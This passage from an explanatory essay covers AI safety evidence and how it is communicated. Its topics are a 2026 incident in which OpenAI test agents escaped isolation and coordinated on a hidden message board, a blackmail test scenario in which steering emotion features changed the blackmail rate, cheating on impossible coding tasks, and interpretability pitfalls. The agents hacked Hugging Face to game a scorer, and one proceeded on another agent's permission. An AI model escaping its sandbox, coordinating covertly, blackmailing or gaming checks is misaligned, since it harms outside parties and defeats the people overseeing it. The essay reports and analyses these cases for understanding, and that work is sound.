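The usual reply is that a stress test looks for failures too rare to show up in ordinary testing. If a model did something dangerous in one conversation in 10,000, a tester who read 100 ordinary conversations would have about a 1% chance of seeing it. A service that handled a million conversations a day would produce about 100 cases. Testers who create difficult conditions can find such a failure before the public does.

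This is a good reason to run the tests, but it does not show that the model has a human motive. Even if the model is role-playing, its behaviour is not harmless, because a model that plays a blackmailer while connected to a real email account sends a real threat. Critics and defenders could at least agree that the model produced threats under certain contrived conditions, for reasons the test did not establish.

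If Anyone Builds It's *Will there be warning shots?*, a page accompanying a book on the danger of superhuman AI, says that people in 2010 expected the world to take notice if an AI ever lied to its creators or tried to escape. It describes the actual response to such demonstrations as "a collective shrug", and suggests this was partly because the behaviour occurred in a small fraction of runs, in contrived laboratory scenarios, and may have been role-play.

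### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents attacked a real company without any human telling them to. An agent is an AI model that can act on a computer, for example by running programs, as well as write text. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was testing how well its agents could exploit flaws in software. It ran them on isolated virtual computers, with weaker safeguards than its public products have.

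OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the company's agents, which were supposed to work separately and without internet access, found ways to leave one another messages and get online. They then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and obtained some private data. They also gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's research infrastructure. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI traced it to its agents on 20 July and said so publicly the next day.

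OpenAI let two staff members from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spend six days on its premises. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files through an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many of the agents had been given impossible tasks by accident.

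At first the press gave a simpler and more innocent explanation. On 29 July, Fortune (2026) wrote that the AI "didn't know it was hacking" and was only completing a task. A Hugging Face employee who had worked on the company's investigation said that the agent had not been trying to break things. The August reports complicate this explanation. OpenAI published excerpts from the reasoning that agents write out as they work, including one that called the attack "arguably unauthorized". In another case, an agent paused because its task did not cover harming real systems, then continued after a second agent posted permission. Other agents refused to take part.

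The two August reports also emphasise different motives. OpenAI says a primary driver was agents' attempts to look up solutions. METR concludes that the attack seemed mainly aimed at understanding the automatic scorer rather than stealing the answers. The accounts overlap, because OpenAI also found that most agents already had the answer they needed. In their written reasoning, these agents assumed the scorer would check how they had obtained it, so they kept looking for a way to deceive it. The scorer did not check this, and the break-in did not improve their scores. "AI hacks a company to cheat on a test" is easy to understand and roughly right, but it leaves out the agents' mistaken belief about the scorer.

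Both reports have limits. METR had more than a thousand very long transcripts to analyse and delegated much of the reading to AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable. OpenAI could redact non-public information, though METR says the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions except where noted. METR also admits that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting outside investigators affected some of its judgement calls in drafting. It took no payment from OpenAI but accepted free use of OpenAI's models. The investigators did not try to confirm the claims in OpenAI's own report.

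The break-in bears on the argument about stress tests. Nobody had written a scenario in which attacking Hugging Face was the agents' only way out. The 1,200 agents on the message board were a small minority of the tens of thousands OpenAI had launched in these experiments, at most 6% if there were at least 20,000. A behaviour confined to a minority still did damage, partly because agents that discovered something could pass it on.

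But the conditions mattered here too. OpenAI later found that agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure in this evaluation could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the software and instructions that surround the public version of ChatGPT. The incident is strong evidence of what agents can do when safeguards are weak, but much weaker evidence about the products people use every day. It is no evidence that the agents wanted to survive.

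### From August to November

OpenAI was the first to respond. By 26 August it had quarantined the model mainly responsible, delayed some of its training, and paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful attempts) on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. OpenAI links these steps to the break-in, but also says the abilities of its next model, Astra, were a separate reason for stronger safeguards. The break-in therefore probably explains much, but perhaps not all, of the delay.

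*Lawmakers unveil new bill to secure AI agents* (Sabin, 2026) reported on 3 September that Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, were introducing a bill to set security standards for companies. The headline presents the bill as coming after the breach, but that order doesn't establish that the two congressmen would have done nothing without it.

On 9 September the Republican senator Josh Hawley wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to open an inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in. Reuters' *OpenAI Faces US Senate Probe into Hugging Face Hack* (2026) quotes him as citing "new, disturbing evidence". According to Kapko (2026), in *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*, he called the decisions of OpenAI's leaders "reckless" and used recent warnings that AI could destroy humanity to strengthen his case. General warnings about AI had been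 available for years, and the break-in gave him a particular company to question.

A subcommittee that Hawley chairs held a hearing called "Rogue AI" on 30 September. Liu (2026) reports in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* that the break-in dominated the hearing. Hawley argued that developers should pay for the damage their systems cause, and said that Altman had declined an invitation to testify. The senators disagreed about whether slowing AI development would let China take the lead. On 29 September, the group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology had sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law. It asked for a court order rather than money, and OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit".

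California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sent OpenAI a subpoena in October and sued the company on 16 November. The state accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and of misleading the public about the safety of its testing, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. The state wants a court order and penalties of $2,500 per violation against each defendant. No court has yet ruled on the claims.

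Bonta blamed the break-in on a company culture that put growth before safety and dismissed "science fiction fantasies of rogue AI systems run amok," according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singled it out over a problem that every major AI company had identified.

Bonta's complaint also cited the number of incidents in which OpenAI lost control of its AI. OpenAI had publicly reported 27 but told investigators of more than 80, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. The article warns that this doesn't mean 80 successful attacks, although Bonta's phrase "one of 80 known incidents" could be read that way. The count also doesn't show how often control was lost, because it doesn't include the number of tests. Eighty incidents in 1,000 tests would be a much higher rate than 80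 in ten million. The figure is most useful as evidence of how open OpenAI was, because the gap between 27 and 80 doesn't depend on how many tests it ran.

Bonta sued 118 days after OpenAI admitted its role. The American drug law of 1962 came only 87 days after the *Washington Post* story on thalidomide, but Kefauver's bill was already pending, whereas the House bill on AI agents was new. From August to November, only OpenAI's own decisions had immediately changed how anyone trained an AI model, though the lawsuits could still lead to binding orders.

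### A curve that few people can feel

METR also publishes statistical evidence about AI. It measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks the model completes about half the time. Task length is the time a skilled person would need. A single score means little to a layperson. The important finding is that the time horizon has grown roughly exponentially, doubling repeatedly.

People are bad at judging exponential growth. Suppose a model can complete one-hour tasks and this time horizon doubles every four months. After two years, or six doublings, it will be 64 hours. Someone who sees the first doubling, from one hour to two, and expects another hour every four months will predict only seven. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, think this bias is one reason forecasts of rapid AI progress attract attention briefly and then seem unrealistic.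 They add that even highly educated people underestimate exponential growth, including those who know about the bias.

A second disadvantage of a time-horizon chart is that it shows an ability and leaves readers to work out what harm that ability could do. The EPA's lead chart did not have this problem, because one of its two lines showed lead in people's blood. The break-in showed how one kind of ability could do harm, since agents combined their skills to attack a company. Hawley's inquiry, the hearing and both lawsuits concerned the break-in.

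The chart may still have had some influence. Company leaders and officials who follow such measurements may have worried more about the break-in because they already knew how quickly the agents were improving. Trippenbach and colleagues did not test a time-horizon chart on the public, so their explanation is an inference from general research on exponential growth.

### Which warnings people find convincing

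In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 short written messages, three on each of six themes, with 1,063 Americans. Each person saw fifteen different sets of four messages and chose the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs did best and those about children also did very well, while those about existential risk came last overall. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had a modest effect.

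The researchers conclude that concrete, immediate risks persuade people better than abstract ones. Their method can only rank messages against each other, so a message in last place might still persuade many people on its own. The themes also differ in more than concreteness. Losing a job, for example, is both easier to picture and more likely to happen to the reader. The organisations behind the paper want to mobilise the public, so they were looking for messages that would work.

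Stories did not always work well. The mental health theme scored poorly mostly because of one message, a story about a person whom an AI therapist had made doubt what was real. Jobs were the most successful theme, and people in focus groups cared a great deal about them, but they rarely connected their own risk with politics and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

The paper also uses internet search records as evidence of real behaviour. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed close to zero through several prominent warnings from experts, then rose in late August 2025 when the press reported suicides linked to AI chatbots, including that of the teenager Adam Raine. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that such cases lead people to think the outcome is more common than it may be, but still recommend using vivid stories of present harm "regardless of how common they may be". Those stories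 may well draw attention, but the same approach kept lawsuits over Bendectin going after the studies had cleared the drug.

When these messages were tested, advocates had no real incident that resembled the larger danger they were warning about, but by the following summer they did. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups in which liberal and conservative men and women turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened. In the first round, on 28 and 29 July, participants heard a scripted argument that people should take catastrophic risks seriously because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run leading AI companies, had warned about them. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

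For the second round, on 13 and 20 August, the firm replaced the warnings with a simple account of the break-in. Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect" and says that the future risks no longer seemed like implausible scaremongering. People began to mention films such as *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *Terminator*. The new script included an acknowledgment that AI risk sounds like science fiction, which may also have prompted these mentions.

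This evidence is only suggestive. The firm published no sample sizes or scores, and it changed other parts of the script at the same time, including replacing a claim that AI makes people dumber with one that AI dehumanises them. The new claim scored much better. Any of these changes could have made the script more convincing. A proper experiment would randomly assign people to hear scripts that differed only in the account of the break-in.

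In the first round, participants already supported all six proposed policies, including government testing and compulsory incident reports, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The break-in made a distant risk believable to them, but their support for the policies did not depend on that belief. Most had not heard of the break-in before their session, although Hugging Face had announced it weeks earlier. Unlike Alan Kurdi's death, it had no photograph that could spread by itself, and somebody had to explain it.

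### When warning shots have led to treaties

OpenAI calls the break-in a "warning shot" for itself and the world. One of the three outside investigators, in a personal post on Planned Obsolescence, calls it a major warning shot and adds that it might be the last. Some people have hoped for such an event. A former director of public engagement at the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, said he hoped something bad would happen and that AI would undeniably be the cause.

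That quotation comes from The Option Space, a newsletter on AI and geopolitics, which examined whether earlier warning shots had led to international agreements. It counts any event that made extreme future risks seem real as a warning shot, whether or not the event did much harm. Its clearest example of one that led to agreements is Chernobyl, the Soviet reactor that exploded in April 1986. Governments completed two binding conventions on nuclear accidents within five months. The International Atomic Energy Agency already existed, the Soviet Union was already a member, and the agency's staff could draft treaties.

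Other events led to less international action. The accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 released very little radiation and harmed no other country, so governments treated it as an American problem. About 140,000 people left their homes, but no treaty followed. The American industry set up a body to inspect its own plants, and that body became the model for an international association after Chernobyl. The Fukushima accident of 2011 received the same maximum severity rating as Chernobyl but produced only a non-binding plan. Covid-19 led to a treaty after more than three years of negotiation, but the United States did not join, and the treaty cannot be directly enforced.

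The Option Space identifies five conditions that made an agreement more likely. The table compares Chernobyl with the Hugging Face break-in, which the survey does not cover.

| Condition | Chernobyl | Hugging Face break-in |
|---|---|---|
| An institution was ready | Yes, the International Atomic Energy Agency | No body with both technical expertise and the standing to convene governments |
| The cause was clear | Yes, investigators could trace the fallout to one reactor | Yes, OpenAI confirmed that its agents were responsible |
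| The harm crossed borders | Yes, across much of Europe | Little, though California alleges that OpenAI's agents also reached Australian government data in June |
| Political interests were aligned | Largely, under international pressure and a new Soviet openness | No, American senators were divided over competition with China |
| A solution was ready | Yes, rules on notification and assistance | Partly, in proposals for national rules |

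According to the survey, attribution would be particularly difficult for AI, because a failure might come from the model, its user or a company's choices. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI had detailed records and admitted its role within five days of the announcement. An incident in which no company kept or released such records would be harder to explain.

These conditions are a reasonable checklist, but they can't predict much. The newsletter derived them from the handful of cases it studied. Five conditions that can each be present or absent give 32 combinations, so a few cases will fit many different explanations. The newsletter also gives the ozone hole more credit for the Montreal Protocol than the negotiators' records support. It describes its result as a rough map rather than a predictive model.

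### A fact or a conclusion

The writer Gwern, in *What Is an 'AI Warning Shot'?*, objects to the idea of a warning shot, calling it "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". The essay discusses Sydney, a Microsoft chatbot persona that threatened users. Some people saw it as a sign of worse to come, while others saw a bug that was easy to fix. Because a warning shot by definition does little harm, people can always treat that as proof that the danger was exaggerated. Gwern compares this with the near misses of the Cold War, which some people cite as evidence that nuclear war came close and others as evidence that it was never going to happen.

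Gwern also calls the definition circular, because it amounts to promising to believe in a risk once something has made you believe in it. That is true if a warning shot means whatever convinces people. But we can also ask how strongly an event supports a claim, regardless of who finds it convincing. Suppose an incident is five times as likely to happen if companies are going to lose control of much more powerful systems than if they are not. Someone who had put the chance of losing control at 10% should now put it at about 36%, while someone who had put it at 0.1% should raise it only to about 0.5%. The incident is equally strong evidence for both people, but only the first has much reason to demand action.

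This explains how people can agree on every fact about the break-in and still disagree about whether it was a warning. It also leaves room for mistakes, because people can dispute the number five. If agents attack other companies only when safeguards are as weak as they were in July, the incident is better evidence of how OpenAI ran its tests than of what more powerful systems will do. Bonta takes roughly that view in his lawsuit, and he still demands changes.

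The best evidence for Gwern's argument comes from inside OpenAI. In late May, more than a month before the break-in, a team there noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet when they should not have been able to. The leaders who handled a security incident on 5 July did not understand the message board's significance. Staff closed the security holes they had found and rebuilt the affected system, which incidentally erased the messages. The tests then resumed, and by 8 July the agents had set up a new board.

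A recognised warning did not prevent the next incident. According to California's complaint, on 20 September, after OpenAI had introduced its stronger security, an agent in a training run escaped its isolated environment and contacted an outside chatbot. IBTimes UK reports the state's claim that OpenAI detected this within minutes but that the run continued for another two hours before human reviewers stepped in.

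## How findings from inside AI models have been shown and misread

The Hugging Face break-in was an event that people could follow once somebody had described it. Researchers who look inside an AI model instead start with long lists of unlabelled numbers, so the public usually sees a name for a pattern in those numbers, often with a demonstration of what the model does when researchers strengthen the pattern.

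### Golden Gate Claude

In May 2024, Anthropic gave a famous demonstration of a finding from inside its model Claude 3 Sonnet. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton et al., 2024) describes how Anthropic's researchers used a second, simpler network to break down the model's activations into millions of features. One feature was most active on passages about the Golden Gate Bridge, in several languages, and on photographs of it. When the researchers fixed that feature at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model replied that it was the bridge.

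Anthropic then let the public talk to the altered model, Golden Gate Claude, for about a day. If someone asked it how to spend ten dollars, it might suggest driving across the bridge and paying the toll. People needed no training to understand this, and they could check the label themselves because they knew the bridge and could see that the answers kept returning to it.

The demonstration showed that the feature could influence the model's answers at an extreme setting, but showed little about what it does at ordinary strength. Templeton and colleagues also found features they associated with deception, flattery and unsafe computer code. They warned against reading much into the existence of these features, because a model can represent the concept of lying without lying. A layperson would also find the label "deception" much harder to check than one naming a bridge.

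### How researchers found a feature called "desperate"

In April 2026 Anthropic published a study of features with more troubling names, *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar et al., 2026). The researchers looked for representations of emotions in the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had good reason to expect them, because a language model learns by predicting human text, and an angry customer writes differently from a satisfied one. A model that represents emotions should therefore predict text better.

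They built the features in five steps:

1. They listed 171 words for emotions, such as "happy", "calm" and "desperate".
2. They had the model write one-paragraph stories in which a character felt each emotion, with 12 stories on each of 100 topics. That makes 1,200 stories per emotion and about 205,000 in all, of which they checked 300 by hand.
3. They recorded the model's activations as it processed each story. They skipped roughly the first 50 words, so that the emotion would be clear by then, and averaged the rest.
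4. For each emotion, they took the average over its stories and subtracted the average over all the emotions.
5. They removed patterns that also varied in emotionally neutral text, because these had sometimes affected the results.

The key step is to subtract the average activations for stories about all emotions from the average for stories about desperation. Suppose the activations were only two numbers, averaging 8 and 5 for desperation and 8 and 2 for all emotions. Subtracting leaves 0 and 3. The first number is high in both sets, perhaps just because they are all stories, so it cancels out. The second is higher when the character is desperate. Researchers can then score any new text by how strongly its activations follow the resulting pattern. The real patterns have far more numbers, and the study mostly used those from a layer about two thirds of the way through the model.

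Sofroniew and colleagues then checked whether the features responded to meaning. In one test, a user mentioned taking the painkiller Tylenol for a sore back, and only the number of milligrams changed. As the dose became dangerous, the "afraid" feature became more active and the "calm" feature less active. This is good evidence that the features do more than react to emotional words.

They also had the model choose between pairs of activities from a set of 64, and scored the activities from those choices the way chess players are rated from their games. Strengthening the "blissful" feature while the model processed an activity raised that activity's score by 212 points on average. If two activities had been equally popular, the model would then choose the one with the raised score about 77% of the time. Strengthening "hostile" lowered the score by 303 points.

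### What happened in the blackmail scenario

The researchers also tracked the "desperate" feature through a version of the blackmail test from 2025. In Anthropic's post for general readers, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), the model plays an email assistant called Alex, and the executive in charge of replacing it is having an affair.

The desperation feature first rose at an email in which the executive begged a colleague to keep quiet, when it was tracking someone else's desperation. It rose again as the model wrote its own reasoning, and spiked where the model noted that only seven minutes remained and decided on blackmail. It returned to normal when the model went back to ordinary emails. Sofroniew and colleagues stress that these features follow whichever emotion matters at that point in the text and do not, by themselves, record a lasting state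 of the assistant. "Claude was desperate" is therefore a poor summary.

A feature that rises before blackmail might only accompany it, so the researchers used steering to test whether it was a cause. Without steering, the model chose blackmail in 22% of runs across a set of similar scenarios. Strengthening "desperate" raised the rate, and strengthening "calm" reduced it. Anthropic's post gives the steered rates only in a chart. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, by the psychologists Goldenberg and Gross (2026), reports that the rate rose to 72% with more desperation and less calm, and fell to 0% with the opposite steering. In at least one other retelling online, the rate climbs towards 100%.

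The increase from 22% to 72% is large, but it applies to an early, unreleased snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic writes that the released model rarely behaves this way, so neither figure estimates how often users would have encountered this behavior.

Some other steering results are harder to explain simply. A moderate increase in "angry" raised the rate of blackmail, but a large increase made the model reveal the affair to the whole company, which destroyed its own leverage. Weakening "nervous" also raised the rate, and Anthropic suggests this was because it removed the model's hesitation. That is plausible, but if weakening "nervous" had lowered the rate, someone could just as easily have said that a less nervous model has less need to blackmail anyone. When labels come from human psychology, so many explanations are available that almost any result can seem to fit.

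The researchers found something similar in programming tasks that the model could not complete honestly. When they strengthened the "desperate" pattern, the model cheated more often, sometimes while its written reasoning stayed calm and methodical. This is probably the study's best argument for looking inside models, since someone who read only the output in those cases would have seen no sign of the pattern. The result shows that such a pattern can affect behavior without appearing in the text. It does not show how often this happens without intervention, because the researchers had strengthened the pattern themselves.

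### How the story changed in the retelling

Two of the limits that Sofroniew and colleagues set on their findings matter most to the public. The blackmail figures came from an earlier snapshot of the model, and the study does not imply that the model feels anything. The table shows how five accounts treat these limits.

| Account | Earlier, unreleased snapshot | No claim of feeling | Other details |
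|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract of the study | Not mentioned | Stated | Names the model only as Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Anthropic's post | Stated, but far below the opening summary | Stated | Gives the 22% for a set of scenarios |
| The Decoder | Missing from the key points, stated in the article | Stated | Attaches the 22% to a single scenario |
| The Transmitter | Stated | Stated | Describes a threat against a user who wants to restrict the model |
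| Goldenberg and Gross | Not mentioned | Stated | Give the steered rates of 72% and 0% |

The Decoder's news article *Anthropic discovers "functional emotions" in Claude that influence its behavior* opens with three key points. A reader who stopped there would have learned that the model chose blackmail in 22% of cases, and could easily have mistaken this for the behavior of the product on sale. CMOtech, a news site for marketing managers, qualified the figure in the same sentence with only a few extra words.

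Goldenberg and Gross, who wrote the most critical of these accounts, also left out the snapshot. They were asking whether the model has emotions, and the snapshot doesn't affect that question, but it matters a great deal for judging how dangerous the product is.

All five accounts state that the study makes no claim about feelings, but the vocabulary around that disclaimer can still suggest them. Sofroniew and colleagues call their finding "functional emotions", meaning patterns of expression and behaviour modelled on those of a person under the influence of an emotion. In The Transmitter's *What can AI teach us about 'emotions'?*, the neuroscientist Nicole Rust compares the term with a laptop's "memory". A laptop stores and retrieves information, but nobody supposes that it experiences remembering. She thinks a different word from "emotion" would probably prevent confusion, but that better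 options are hard to find.

Goldenberg and Gross object to the term for a different reason. They don't require a conscious feeling, but they argue that emotions both help a person interpret a situation and reorganise how the person responds to it, as when fear narrows attention and speeds up decisions. They accept part of the evidence for interpretation but find no evidence of reorganisation, and conclude that the model has learned to represent emotional concepts. They ran no experiments of their own. Attention inside a language model depends on its activations, so researchers could test whether an emotion feature narrows it.

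This disagreement matters less for safety than it might seem. If strengthening a pattern more than triples the rate of blackmail, a company has a reason to monitor the pattern, whatever it is called. Anthropic makes a similar point in defending its vocabulary, arguing that "desperate" refers to a specific, measurable pattern. But readers who don't know that definition will take the word in its ordinary sense. The Decoder reports that critics on social media accused the company of treating the model as human.

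The feature's name is also partly a choice. The researchers started from the word "desperate" and looked for the matching feature, which ties the label to the data more closely than naming a feature after finding it would. But the words it made most likely in the model's output included "urgent" and "bankrupt" as well as "desperate", and in a scenario with a deadline seven minutes away, "urgency" might describe it about as well. A headline saying that an AI model blackmails people more often when its urgency feature is strong would rest on the same evidence and cause much less alarm.

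### The global workspace and the word "conscious"

In July 2026 Anthropic published a finding whose name could easily lead to an even larger misreading. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, by Gurnee and colleagues, borrows from global workspace theory, a theory of consciousness. According to the theory, the brain does most of its processing in separate systems, out of awareness, and information becomes conscious when it enters a limited shared space where many systems can use it. Gurnee and colleagues reported that some of the middle layers of a language model contain something comparable, a small set of patterns that the model can put into words. They called it the J-space.

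Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) opens by asking readers to notice how little of their own brain activity they can access, and explains that scientists sometimes call this small part "consciously accessible". The paper itself begins by comparing the mind to an ocean. These comparisons help a layperson distinguish the information a model can report from the much larger amount of computation it can't, but they also introduce consciousness before the reader has seen any evidence.

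Axios' *Anthropic says Claude has carved out its own space to ponder* (2026) said near the start that Anthropic had not shown that Claude feels or experiences anything, but added that the finding gave "fresh ammunition" to the debate over machine consciousness. The phrase "own space to ponder" in the headline makes the model sound like a person. A week after the announcement, *J-Space* (2026), an article on the Hugging Face site, noted that headlines were claiming Anthropic had found consciousness, and that earlier research had also prompted several announcements about reading a model's mind.

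Anthropic had invited outside experts to comment, which gave journalists more than the company's own view. They included Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who had helped develop the theory that inspired the study, according to Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They were especially well qualified to judge the comparison, but also had an especially strong reason to be interested in a new application of the theory. Dehaene and Naccache explain in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026) that they exchanged questions with one of the researchers for several weeks and that the report changed partly in response. This probably improved the paper, but it also made them something between reviewers and collaborators.

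The harshest response was *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall*, published in The Intrinsic Perspective, a newsletter on consciousness. It calls the J-space an "unfalsifiable tracker of consciousness" and complains that press releases and research are becoming hard to tell apart, and that the paper is too big for critics to answer quickly. If researchers select patterns because the model can put them into words, they can't then present the model's ability to report those patterns as a discovery. But experiments can still test whether the model also uses the same patterns for reasoning, as Anthropic claims.

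Someone who reads "global workspace" as "consciousness" assumes both that the model's workspace resembles the brain's and that a workspace is enough for consciousness. The study offers evidence only for the first assumption. Many philosophers and scientists reject the second, and no experiment on a language model could settle that dispute by itself.

### How correlation turns into cause

Misleading names can distort findings, and so can the verbs that connect those names to behaviour. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, analyse such verbs using a ladder that the computer scientist Judea Pearl devised for questions about causes, where each rung requires stronger evidence than the one below it. Their example is a model's refusal to answer a harmful request.

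| Rung | Question | What a positive result supports | What it does not support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do certain activations go along with refusal? | Researchers can predict refusal from this layer | This layer computes refusal |
| Intervention | Does changing the activations change how often the model refuses? | Changing them here affects refusal under the tested conditions | This is the mechanism of refusal, or it will work against new tricks |
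| Counterfactual | For one harmful request that the model answered, what change would have made it refuse? | That change would have worked in that case | The same change would work for other requests |

A probe can show that a model's activations correlate with its refusals, but not that they cause them, because an earlier layer may cause both. Steering can show that changing the activations changes the output. Joshi and colleagues describe a successful steering experiment as having found a "control handle". The handle may affect several concepts at once, or influence the output by a route the model doesn't normally use.

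The emotion study fits the ladder of causation quite well. The rise in the "desperate" feature before the blackmail is an association, and the change in the blackmail rate under steering is the result of an intervention. When Sofroniew and colleagues write that the features "causally influence" the model's outputs, they claim only what their experiment supports. "The model blackmailed him because it was desperate" is a counterfactual claim about one run, and it needs more evidence.

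Some of the steered runs do support a causal conclusion. If the blackmail rate was 22% without steering and 72% with it, at least 50 of every 72 steered blackmails (69%) would not have happened without the steering. The same calculation gives the share of thalidomide cases due to the drug. But it explains only the blackmails that the researchers induced. Steering in the opposite direction apparently eliminated the original 22%, but that doesn't prove desperation had caused them, just as aspirin curing a headache doesn't prove that a lack of aspirin caused it.

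Joshi and colleagues ran a pilot study of how often researchers use stronger language than their methods support. They collected 186 claims from 50 papers on the internal workings of models and compared the rung each method could reach with the rung the wording implied. For example, if a paper used a probe and wrote that the model "encodes" a concept, the claim counted as two rungs too high, because "encodes" can imply that the model depends on that information.

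Of the 185 claims that could be scored, 99 (53.5%) used language that could suggest more than the method had shown. The gap was one rung for 76 claims and two rungs for 23. The rate was about 53% in both the abstracts and the rest of the papers, so a shortage of space does not explain the wording. The rate averaged 64% in papers that looked for the "circuit" responsible for a behaviour, compared with 35% in papers on practical applications.

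AI models did the classifying behind these numbers, and seven of them agreed only moderately about the size of the gaps (0.56, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). A human check of 43 claims found that 84% needed no correction. The scheme also ignores hedging, so "may encode" counts the same as "encodes". When Joshi and colleagues stopped counting 12 claims that rested only on conventional wording, the rate fell to 47.0%. They ask readers not to cite the result as evidence that the findings themselves are untrustworthy. The result measures what a hurried reader could take away, and they give policymakers as an example of such readers.

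Some of the distortion in news reports may begin with the wording of the papers themselves. A journalist who writes that a model "represents deception" may be repeating a paper accurately, but specialists often use the phrase to mean only that a probe can distinguish deceptive text from honest text.

### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

Even a carefully worded claim can be wrong if the method would have produced a finding when there was no real effect. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 neuroscience experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis of the time found brain regions that seemed to respond, because it tested thousands of small volumes of the brain without correcting for the number of tests.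 Some passed by chance, like the three categories of birth defect that seemed to be linked to Bendectin.

The AI equivalent of the dead fish is a network with random numbers in place of what it would have learned in training. Such a network can't do anything useful, so any mechanism a method finds in it is false. Yet researchers have obtained plausible results from random networks with most of the main interpretability methods, including probes and the kind of tool that found the Golden Gate Bridge feature.

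Probes show most clearly how findings from inside a model can be misread. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes an experiment on BERT, an older language model, with 1,000 film reviews. For each layer, a probe learned to tell favourable reviews from unfavourable ones. The researchers then replaced BERT's learned numbers with random ones, trained the probes again, and repeated this 100 times. The probes on every layer of the real model did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than the probes on the random networks.

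A random network has not learned what "awful" means, but the numbers it produces still contain a scrambled version of the word. A probe trained on the labelled reviews can learn which of those numbers go along with bad reviews. A researcher who compared the probe's score only with guessing would credit the model with what the probe had learned.

The remedy is to use the random networks as a comparison group, like the unexposed mothers in the studies of Bendectin. If *B* is the number of random networks and *k* of them do at least as well as the real model, the probability of such a result by chance is estimated as

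*p* = (1 + *k*) ÷ (*B* + 1).

With 100 random networks, *p* is about 0.01 if none of them matches the real model and about 0.21 if 20 do. Some findings hold up under this comparison. When probes identified parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, the middle layers of BERT beat the random networks, though by much less than they beat a simple baseline.

In a similar experiment on geography, researchers used probes to predict the latitude and longitude of places from a small model's activations. The numbers the model assigns to each word before further processing already accounted for about 45% of the variation in location. Random layers reduced this to about 38%, while the trained layers improved it slightly. The model had learned something about where places are, but reporting only the final score would have exaggerated how much its later layers contributed.

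This problem affects some of the emotion study's results but not others. Sofroniew and colleagues found that features for similar emotions resembled each other, and that the main differences between features matched dimensions psychologists use for human emotions. A diagram of this looks impressive, but they write that they did not find it surprising, because much simpler tools might produce a similar map from the stories alone. The steering results are safer, since a random network can't write a coherent threat. A suitable comparison for those results is to disturb the model just as strongly with an unrelated pattern. The different effects of "calm", "angry" and "nervous" partly serve this purpose, because they make it unlikely that every disturbance raises the rate of blackmail.

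### What brain pictures do to readers

The closest experiments on whether such distortions change what people believe concern brain science. In *Seeing is Believing*, McCabe and Castel (2008) gave 156 students short articles with faulty arguments. One claimed that watching television improves mathematical ability because both activate the same part of the brain. Students rated the reasoning as better when the article came with a picture of a brain than when it came with a bar chart or no picture. Many writers took this as proof that brain images are especially persuasive.

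Later studies mostly failed to reproduce the persuasive effect of brain images. Michael and colleagues (2013), in *On the (Non)Persuasive Power of a Brain Image*, repeated one of the original experiments ten times with nearly 2,000 people. When they combined the original data with their own, a brain image raised agreement with an article by 0.07 points on a four-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.00 to 0.14), equivalent to one reader in fourteen moving up by a point. Hook and Farah (2013), in *Look Again*, also found little or no effect in three experiments with 988 people.

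The persuasive effect of words about the brain has held up better. In *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations*, Weisberg and colleagues (2008) gave people good and bad explanations of psychological findings, some with irrelevant statements about the brain added. On a scale from −3 to +3, 81 people with no neuroscience training rated the bad explanations at about −0.7 without the added statements and about 0.2 with them. Their ratings of the good explanations hardly changed. Students in a neuroscience course were also swayed, but experts were not.

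Bennett and McLaughlin later pooled 60 experiments in *Neuroscience Explanations Really Do Satisfy* (2024) and found that adding irrelevant neuroscience to an explanation had a small but reliable effect, making people rate it higher. The effect was stronger for text than for images, and stronger when researchers asked how satisfying the explanation was rather than how convincing.

These participants read about human minds, and most readers know less about AI models than about people, so the effect could easily be larger or smaller for AI. If the pattern does hold, a coloured chart of a rising feature should mislead people less than a sentence giving that feature as the reason for the model's behaviour. A reader who learns that the model blackmailed an executive while its "desperate" feature was high may feel that this explains the blackmail, although the study's steering results leave several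 explanations open.

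## Whether an interpretability finding can be made plain and stay true

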